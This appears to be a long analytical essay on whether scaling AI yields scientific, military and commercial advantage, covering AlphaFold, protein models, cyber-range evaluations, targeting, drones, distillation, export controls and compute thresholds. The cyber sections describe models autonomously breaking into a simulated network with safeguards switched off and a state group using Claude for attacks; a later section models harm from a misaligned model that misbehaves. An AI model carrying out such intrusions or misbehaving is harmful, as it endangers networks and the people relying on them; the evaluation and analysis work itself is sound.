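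AlphaFold 2 took very little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates about 3 × 10^21 operations, in the same range as GPT-2 and roughly 7,000 times fewer than GPT-4. It has 93 million parameters, which would be very few for a language model.

The expensive input was data, about 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited over five decades in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 per structure, the archive would cost about $17 billion to replace. The problem was also unusually well posed. The task was to predict a set of coordinates from a sequence, and CASP had provided a fair way to score predictions since 1994.

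Few other questions in biology offer the advantages AlphaFold had, including about 170,000 known protein structures to train on. Nobody has a comparable set of reliable records showing which molecules cured a disease and why. AlphaFold is therefore quite a good argument for paying laboratories to collect large, clean sets of measurements, but a poor one for spending more on frontier models.

AlphaFold hasn't replaced experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with experimental data and found that many matched closely, but some with high confidence scores were wrong in places. They recommend treating each prediction as a hypothesis.

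### Do larger biological models still improve?

Protein language models are the closest biological equivalent of the models behind ChatGPT. They learn to predict hidden amino acids in millions of natural protein sequences, and developers have scaled them up in the same way.

Whether larger models do better depends on the task. ProteinGym, a benchmark by Notin and colleagues (2023), compares a model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein with over 200 sets of laboratory measurements. For Meta's ESM-2 models, the correlation between predictions and measurements rises from 0.39 at 150 million parameters to 0.41 at 650 million, then falls to 0.40 at 15 billion. In *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?* (2025), Notin found the same pattern across several families of models. Smaller models that also used a protein's structure or its evolutionary relatives did better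 than the largest models.

This is probably because predicting natural sequences is a different skill from judging whether a protein works. Some sequences are common in databases because biologists have studied their species heavily. A larger model learns this bias better, which lowers its loss but doesn't help it predict the effect of a mutation. Language models have a milder version of this gap between loss and usefulness.

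Scaling has a better record in protein design. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained ESM3 in three sizes, up to 98 billion parameters, and the larger versions were better at producing proteins to a specification. One ESM3 design was a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Larger versions of ProGen3 (Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) generated plausible proteins from a wider range of families than smaller versions did, and they improved more when the researchers then trained them on laboratory measurements.

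That last finding may reconcile the two sets of results. A large model seems to learn information that its raw predictions don't reflect, and a modest amount of experimental data can make that information usable. If so, scaling and laboratory work make each other more valuable, and a developer who bought only more compute would miss most of the benefit.

### AI's effect on science as a whole

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41 million natural science papers. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, then compared the careers of scientists who used AI with those who didn't. AI users published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

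But science as a whole became narrower. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar topics lay close together, then measured how widely the papers spread. AI-assisted research covered about 5% less ground than other research, and scientists who built on the same AI paper engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues favour the explanation that AI attracts people to questions with plenty of data, where it can automate established work.

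The individual gains almost certainly overstate what AI does for a typical scientist. People who adopt new tools early tend to be ambitious, well funded and in fast-growing fields, and they would probably have published more anyway. The 5% contraction is small and could partly reflect AI papers describing their methods in similar language. Most of the papers predate today's AI agents, so the study mainly covers older forms of machine learning.

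*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) looked at language models alone and found something different. It studied about two million preprints and identified scientists who had begun writing with AI. Their output rose by about a third on arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on two archives for biology and social science. They also cited a more varied range of earlier work, including newer and less-cited papers. But polished writing stopped being a sign of good research, which makes weak papers harder for reviewers to spot.

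Both studies count papers and citations rather than discoveries, and AI makes papers easier to write. There is little direct evidence that AI has led to more discoveries in laboratories, and the best-known example has been discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company find 44% more new materials. In 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

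Research productivity has been falling for decades in the fields that Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied, so AI would have to raise it a lot just to halt the decline. Mathematics may be the first field where AI does so. OpenAI's October release also fits Hao's account, since the company drew up a list of questions that people had already asked. Even so, four of the other papers in the release cite the new result on the zeta function, and within days mathematicians began publishing work that builds on it.

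## Does scaling produce military advantage?

How much an army gains from a better model depends on its lead over an adversary, so the same model can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Fogelson and colleagues call this kind of value positional. A weapon loses much of its value once the enemy has it too, whereas a proof keeps its value even if a second laboratory finds it the same week.

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat that shows both effects. Two forces of size A and B fire at each other. Each unit of the first destroys enemy units at a rate a, and each unit of the second at a rate b. The quantity

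aA² − bB²

then stays constant throughout the fight. If the forces start equal in size and fight to the end, the better one keeps a fraction √(1 − b/a) of its strength:

| Advantage in effectiveness per unit | Share of the winner's force that survives |
|---|---|
| None | 0% (both sides destroyed) |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 100% | 71% |

A 10% advantage in effectiveness per unit saves 30% of the force, and raising the advantage to 100% saves another 41%. If the enemy matches the improvement, both sides are back where they started, except that they have paid for the upgrade. Numbers count for more than quality, since a force half as effective per unit can compensate with 1.41 times as many units. Real armies retreat, hide and surprise each other, so the percentages are only illustrative.

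### Breaking into a simulated network

Cyber operations are the clearest case of frontier scaling producing a military advantage. Attackers work almost entirely in software, so they can use a better model at once, without building new factories.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two new OpenAI models solved its most difficult range in every completed run, while an earlier one never did. The medians come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

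| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer.

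OpenAI released the three models between July and November 2026, so the change from consistent failure to consistent success took about four months. An attack needs many steps to go right in a row, so modest gains per step can cause a jump like this, as with the burst of proofs in mathematics. Scale probably helped, given how much OpenAI spent on training, but AISI didn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

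The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

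### Do the results carry over to real networks?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) predates Zero Energy and concerns Claude Mythos Preview, but it draws on real software as well as tests. It distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

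The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 organisations that used the model to check their software recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so part of the rise may come from spending more on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it wasted less of the checkers' time. Epoch AI also expects wide access to such models to force defenders to patch much faster.

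Irregular, a company that tests models for the leading developers, attacks real systems with their defences left on. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. On tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evasion, up from 51%. If an operation needed both skills and they were independent, its chance of success would rise only from 43% to 52%, and any further increase would require better evasion. Evasion is also the more important skill for a spy who needs to stay inside a network for months.

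KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that neglect basic security, although defenders could probably detect the attacks. The agency does not see Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

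### How long a cyber lead lasts

An attacker's lead is useful only until the defender fixes the vulnerability. Suppose a company takes seven days to install a security update. If attackers need ten days to turn the published update into an exploit, the company is safe. If a better model cuts that to one day, the company is exposed for six days. If the company then learns to patch within twelve hours, the attackers' tenfold gain in speed no longer helps them. The NCSC now asks organisations to patch within hours.

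Defenders may struggle to match attackers' speed. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. Even with a better model, a defender still needs permission to take a system offline and money to replace it.

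Offensive cyber ability also spreads quickly. In 2025 RAND, a US research institute, gave people hard hacking challenges, and even technical users with chatbots and eight hours almost never solved them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two publicly available models. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The NCSC expects open-weight models, which trail the frontier by four to six months, to match the Zero Energy models' cyber ability during 2027. A state that relies on having the best model therefore has to keep replacing it.

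The recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks does not depend on frontier models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase since September. Many of the attackers use cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

Breaking into networks also doesn't necessarily win wars. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one usually weakens another. Russia's hack of the Viasat satellite network on the first day of its 2022 invasion disabled tens of thousands of modems, but Ukraine kept fighting and found other ways to communicate. AI could ease the trade-off by speeding up careful preparation. Anthropic reported the best-documented case in November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored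 group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few attacks succeeded and Claude sometimes invented credentials that didn't work.

### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) places the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, but names no algorithm and describes no immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

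In July, Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The findings by December covered cryptography people rely on, so they have military value the July results lacked.

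That value depends on secrecy and time. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers could read German submarines' messages until February 1942, when the German navy added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines. For about ten months after that, they could not read most of the messages. A modern codebreaker would likewise lose access to each target that moved to the new standards. Two companies found weaknesses independently in the same period, which suggests that a capable rival could too. In their statement, the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

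A spy agency could still benefit after the move if it has stored old messages and the weakness lets it decrypt them. If the weakness only lets an attacker forge signatures, old messages stay safe. Outsiders can't tell which applies because the companies have named no algorithm. This may explain why two US notices of 2 December seemed to disagree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be right if the people at risk are those who need their secrets kept for decades.

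### Intelligence and targeting

Armed forces widely use AI to find targets. The main US tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other reports and marks possible targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, CSET, 2024) found that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

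Maven's hundredfold saving in staff is the largest measured effect in this field, but the figure is for output in exercises, and other technology also improved over the twenty years compared. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Most of Maven's work here was image recognition, which depends little on frontier language models.

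In the wars of 2025 and 2026, militaries used frontier models mainly to sort intelligence. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that analysts had used AI to sift information before Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel also had spies, smuggled drones and control of the air, so nobody can isolate AI's contribution. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February. According to the Washington Post, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance.

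US Central Command reported striking more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. AI may have made that speed possible, but the strikes did not prevent Iran from stopping most commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. On the first day, a strike also hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary US inquiry blamed outdated data about the building, which had once been part of a neighbouring base. It is unclear whether AI helped choose that target, but faster targeting based on the same records would not have prevented the mistake.

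### Planning and logistics

Some of the better experimental evidence is about planning. The US Air Force reported that in DASH 3, a 2025 experiment in battle management, AI tools produced plans about 90% faster than human teams. Judges considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. After an earlier round, an Air Force general had said that the AI plans were faster but not always workable, so the tools seem to have improved quickly. The plans would face a harder test against an enemy who reacted to them.

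AI was useful in military logistics long before anyone trained large models. In 1991 the US military used a program called DART to schedule transport for the Gulf War, and the Pentagon's research agency later judged that the program had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to replace parts before they fail, has been less successful. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the military services had made limited progress in adopting it, although it had been Pentagon policy for well over a decade.

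For office work, most published figures are counts of users. The Pentagon announced in early 2026 that more than a million people had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial language models. In Merali's trial of consultants, people with better models worked somewhat faster but did not produce better work, which is a reason for caution here.

### Where small models are enough

Small drones, the most heavily used weapon in Ukraine, need almost none of the scale of frontier AI. Both sides fly drones that cost a few hundred dollars, and jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link shortly before impact. A small image-recognition model on board can lock on to the target and finish the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, though this is an estimate and not the result of a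 controlled trial.

An object detector suitable for this can have 3 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The company Auterion agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a $50 million contract, or about $1,500 each. For a drone that costs $500:

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot only | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| With a $1,500 guidance kit | 75% | 1.3 | $2,700 |

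The saving in money is modest, but the saving in drones and pilots is much larger and matters more to an army short of both.

Russia got around jamming without AI by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them, and Ukraine soon copied the idea. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so guidance software keeps some advantages. A bigger model on board would add little to either method, because once a drone hits three targets in four, better guidance can add at most one more hit in every four attempts. Frontier models can still help engineers write the software, but an army probably gains more from building more drones and updating them faster than from having a better model.

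### Organisation, data and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay explain such cases in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as cheap prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information. A military decision also needs data to predict from, judgement about which outcomes matter, and someone able to act. When prediction gets cheaper, the other parts become more valuable, as the price of cars affects the demand for fuel. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by two conditions:

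| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate | People and machines work together |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People decide |

Scheduling transport usually belongs in the top left. Choosing which targets to strike when a school may be next to a base belongs on the right, and in the bottom right if the records are out of date. An enemy will also try to move tasks down the table by using decoys and false signals. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring organisational friction and controversy rather than sudden shifts in power.

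They wrote before AI agents could plan and act, and DASH 3 shows a model doing well at work that looks like judgement. But Zero Energy fits their table better than it first appears. Although the models chose their own methods, AISI set the goal, a computer could check whether they had reached it, and nobody had to decide whether the network was worth attacking.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity most benefit the country that spreads them through its whole economy, which need not be the one that invented them or leads in the most advanced industries. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more from machine tools because it had trained far more ordinary engineers. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed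 forces and find that electricity's military effects were broad and took decades to arrive. The analogy with AI is weak on speed, because electricity needed new wiring in every building, while a developer can send a new model to every computer on a network in a day.

### Would a large enough lead be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024), however, that a big enough lead in AI would outweigh slow military adoption. He says AI systems that do research better than people could compress decades of weapons development into a few years, so a rival even one to three years behind would face an army a generation ahead of its own. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition won the ground campaign in 100 hours with few losses.

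Comparisons with the 1991 Gulf War are contested. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle used simulations of one tank battle to re-examine the war. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries, American losses rose sharply, even though the technology on both sides was the same as before. Biddle concluded that better equipment was decisive because the Iraqis were also making serious mistakes, which the technology made far deadlier. On that reading, AI would widen the gap between competent and incompetent armies more than the gap between two competent ones.

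The argument also needs the lead to survive until the leader can use it. The leader's advantage lasts for

(rival's lag in AI) + (rival's time to field it) − (leader's time to field it)

With invented but plausible numbers, in months:

| Case | Rival's lag | Rival's fielding time | Leader's fielding time | Length of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tool | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| New weapon, slow leader | 6 | 24 | 60 | −30 |
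| AI speeds up the leader's own research and production | 24 | 24 | 6 | 42 |

In the second row, the country with the worse model fields its weapon two and a half years earlier, which illustrates Ding's point. The argument for a decisive lead depends on the third row, in which AI cuts the time needed to design, build and distribute weapons. Current evidence supports only part of that assumption. METR found that AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic, but drug trials show that faster design helps little when the rest of the process stays slow, and tanks and missiles also need factories and testing.

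Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects before letting it gain such a lead. The United States also had a lead that was decisive on paper from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. A superintelligent system might give its owner power that is easier to use than nuclear bombs, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's weapons. Zero Energy makes that less far-fetched than it was in April, but a company network with no defenders is very different from a nuclear command system.

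### Evidence that would separate the two views

Armed forces could use exercises to test Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that reorganising staff and cleaning up data currently bring larger returns than a newer model. They would give some units the newest model and others one a year older, and let half of each group reorganise and clean up their data first. If reorganised units with the old model beat unreorganised units with the new one, that would support Goldfarb and Lindsay. If units with the new model win regardless, scale matters more than they expect. The opposing team would need to adapt during the exercise, because a plan that impresses judges may fail against someone trying to defeat it.

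In cyber operations, the best test would pit a model against defenders who use AI models of different ages. If attackers win about half of contests when the defenders' model is the same age and 55% when it is six months older, a six-month lead is worth little. If they win 95% against the older model, leads are close to decisive in this field, and countries would have reason to spend almost any amount to stay ahead. Sperisen and colleagues also want future tests to include active defenders, because passive targets are no longer hard enough for current models.

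The most informative test of the decisive-lead argument would be how long a weapon takes to go from design to the field. If AI cut that time from years to months for several kinds of weapon, including those that need factories, the third row of the table would start to look realistic. The same would be true if one competent army gained an advantage from AI during a war and the other could not copy it or work around it within a few months. The fibre-optic cable in Ukraine fits the opposite pattern. Much of the cyber evidence will stay secret, because an intelligence agency that is reading an enemy's messages has good reason to let its rivals believe that AI makes no difference.

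## What would a scaling plateau mean for companies and governments?

A lead over a rival, commercial or military, is worth less once the next model is barely better, or once nobody gains much from a better one. People call both of these a plateau, but they are different events. In one, developers add compute, data and research and capability hardly rises. In the other, capability keeps rising but brings customers little extra value. Combining the two gives four situations, each with its own early signs:

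| Situation | Do more inputs still raise capability? | Does more capability still raise value? | What would change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Yes | Yes | Customers leave last year's model for the new one and pay extra for it |
| Overshoot | Yes | No | Loss and test results keep improving, but customers stay with older or cheaper models |
| Stall | No | Yes | A properly trained larger model does worse than the scaling law forecast, while customers still pay extra for whichever model is best |
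| Standstill | No | No | Larger models disappoint, prices fall towards the cost of running a model, and developers cancel chip orders |

A flat loss curve doesn't prove that scaling has stalled. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years, probably because the company was using its chips for other work. To identify a stall, an observer also has to know whether the developer increased its inputs, and developers rarely publish those figures.

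Different tasks can also be in different situations at the same time. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may be in overshoot while a company that wants agents to do whole jobs is still in a climb, where a better model would be worth a lot to it. In SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 test set in a simulated company, the best coding agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

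### Leading or following

A leading company pays for the largest training runs and for the experiments that show how to do them. A follower waits, copies methods that have become public and trains a similar model later for much less. Leading pays better than following if

m × T > F − f

Here m is the extra gross margin per year from having the better model, T is the number of years before followers match it, and F and f are what the leader and the follower spend on development. Take F as $5 billion, the rough cost of a current run with its experiments, and f as $0.5 billion. The values of m and T below are made up:

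| Situation | m, per year | T | Extra margin | Extra cost | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | $20 billion | 6 months | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | +$5.5 billion |
| Overshoot | $5 billion | 6 months | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Stall | $20 billion | 1 month | $1.7 billion | $4.5 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| Standstill | $5 billion | 1 month | $0.4 billion | $4.5 billion | −$4.1 billion |

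In a stall, a new model is hardly better than the old one, so competitors soon catch up with the company that built it. That company would do better to spend its money on products built around the model it already has. If models overshoot what customers need, the sensible strategy is to make a good-enough model as cheap as possible.

Even if AI capabilities keep climbing, leading is profitable only if the lead lasts more than about 2.7 months. Fogelson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 that open-weight models trail the best models by about three months on average, and Britain's cyber agency put the lag at four to six months in late 2026. These lags are uncomfortably close to the break-even point. But the leader keeps some of its extra margin after an open-weight model matches its test scores, since customers still spend far more on closed models.

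The formula also treats each generation separately. If a better model helps its developer build the next one faster, T grows with each generation, and a company might reasonably accept losses for a while to stay in the lead. Fogelson and colleagues point out that heavy spending can also permanently keep a rival out when a capability is unbounded.

Overshoot could cause a standstill by itself. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue a "singularly important" measure because leaders can keep multiplying their compute only while revenue grows quickly enough to justify it. If customers stopped paying for better models, developers would stop funding larger runs, and capability would level off even though the scaling law still held. Lenders who have financed data centres would fare much the same as in a true stall.

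Some companies also want to lead for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer with good practices can push others to adopt them, for example because job candidates tell rival firms which practices attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can do this from second or joint-first place, as Amodei admits. That weakens the safety argument for leading, though the company still has to stay close enough to the frontier to attract staff.

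### How distillation shortens a lead

A follower can catch up sooner through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250,000. The leader may have spent billions learning to train a model that gives such answers.

In the climb example, cutting the lead from six months to two turns the $5.5 billion gain into a loss of about $1.2 billion. Copying alone doesn't take a follower past its teacher, so the follower stays behind while the teacher keeps improving, but it can catch up and remain level in a stall.

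On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much this helped the companies. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an unnamed US official called distillation Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by detecting and blocking distillation. Blocking it would achieve less if it is only one factor among several, and access to chips would matter more.

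### Export controls as a delay

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese developers' compute. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether the capability that matters has an upper limit. If it does, a restricted country eventually catches up, provided that better chips and methods keep raising its effective compute. Controls then act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". If the capability has no upper limit, controls can maintain a lasting gap.

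Their growth rates make it possible to work out how long the delay would be. They assume that hardware improves 1.36-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, and that the leader also triples its spending each year. The leader's effective compute then grows 11.4-fold a year. A rival with a flat budget gets only the shared improvements, which multiply its effective compute by 3.8, so it needs 1.8 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. The last column below assumes that the rival's spending grows 1.7-fold a year. Both start level:

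| Leader reaches the capability after | Delay for a rival with a flat budget | Delay for a rival with growing spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 months | 4 months |
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| 5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 years |

Controls do little to keep a rival from a capability that the leader is about to reach, but much more to keep it from one that is years away. If a measure of capability has no upper limit, the delay keeps the rival behind, because the leader has moved on by the time the rival reaches its old level. Controls will probably not permanently keep a rival from a bounded capability, such as competent hacking of poorly defended networks, but they might give a government the three years it wants to repair those networks.

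A recent US rule offers a chance to test this. Chinese developers could avoid import restrictions by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

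If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed. That is close to the flat-budget case, in which the rival moves at 55% of the leader's speed. Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year, so a lag of four to six months in late 2026 would become 16 to 18 months by late 2028. That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot still expects to keep releasing better models.

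This is weak support for the theory, since it is one company's expectation about the worst case. A model that takes a year to develop might also be a bigger step than one that takes six months, and Chinese chips may replace some of the lost compute. Comparing Chinese and American models over several years will give better evidence. If Fogelson and colleagues are right, the gap on any fixed test should widen and then close, while the gap in time horizons keeps growing.

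Export controls on chips lose most of their value in a stall, because extra chips barely improve the leader's models, while a rival can still catch up using fewer chips and better methods. In overshoot, where models improve beyond what most businesses need, a rival's economy would lose little by using second-best models, though its army might lose more.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three chip-control bills and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. On this view, delaying rivals is useful mainly because the leader can use some of the extra time for safety. A developer that is twelve months ahead could test a model for six months longer and still be six months ahead, though its customers would also wait longer for the model.

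### Rules triggered by training compute

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds are easy to apply, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use, and they exempt small developers.

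Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that these laws largely assume more pretraining is the path to more capable models. At the time, pretraining seemed to be stalling and companies were turning to longer reasoning. The fall in losses during 2026 makes the assumption look better than it did then, but capability also still comes from other sources.

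A model whose pretraining takes 8 × 10^24 operations, and whose RL adds another 10%, uses 8.8 × 10^24 in total, which is below the EU's threshold. Ord roughly estimates that 1,000 times as much inference improves performance about as much as 100 times as much training compute. By that estimate, if the model wrote 30 times as many tokens per answer, it would perform like a model trained with almost ten times as much compute, but its training total would still be 8.8 × 10^24.

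Distillation can create a similar gap. A small model might need only 10^24 operations to learn from the answers of a teacher that took 10^26, and a regulator who looked only at the small model's own training would count it as harmless. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that regulatory frameworks often leave out distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, though these can use a lot of compute and improve models considerably. Epoch AI also notes that different uses of compute don't contribute equally to capability, so even a complete total can mislead. The EU's Act does better than most because its recitals count synthetic data and fine-tuning towards the total, but it doesn't count the compute that customers use after release.

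Ord points out that inference costs recur with every use. If a dangerous ability requires 30 times as many tokens per task, someone who steals the model can run only a thirtieth as many copies on the same chips. Cloud companies know who rents large numbers of chips, so governments could require them to report heavy inference use as well as large training runs. Such reporting would work best for the newest abilities, since the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly.

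### Slower progress and wider spread

Slower progress at the frontier would give safety researchers more time. Fogelson and colleagues offer a simple formula for the harm a misaligned model can be expected to do:

H = ε × r^t

ε is the share of occasions on which the model misbehaves, r is the factor by which the harm from each occasion grows every year as models become more capable, and t is the number of years. Suppose developers halve ε every year but r is 3. Expected harm then rises 1.5-fold a year and more than triples in three years, although the test scores for misbehaviour look better and better. If progress stalled and r fell to 1, the same safety work would cut expected harm to an eighth.

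Existing abilities would still spread if progress at the frontier stalled. If a dollar buys 3.8 times as much effective compute each year as the year before, an ability that requires a $500 million training run today would require one costing about $9 million in three years and $600,000 in five. Fogelson and colleagues think this matters most for dangerous abilities with a threshold, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do this reliably, so a small developer doesn't need to match the frontier to be dangerous.

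More developers also means more chances for something to go wrong. If each model independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 97% with three models but only 37% with a hundred. That would be alarming if a single unsafe model could cause a catastrophe, but having many models may be protective if the safe ones can defend people against the unsafe ones. Models distilled from the same teacher might share its flaws, in which case their chances of being safe wouldn't be independent.

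A stall would therefore leave governments with a fixed set of dangers and limited time to prepare for them. Biosecurity agencies, for instance, could design the screening of DNA orders around what the best models can already do, without worrying that next year's model would get around it. On the figures above, they would have about three to five years before many small developers could train such models themselves, or less if a leading developer published its model's weights or somebody stole them.

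### Limits based on loss

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow frontier development together, which raised the question of how to measure its speed. A limit on compute doesn't account for better methods, which let a developer train a stronger model on the same chips. A model's loss reflects those methods too, and in November Pachocki proposed that developers use it to set shared limits.

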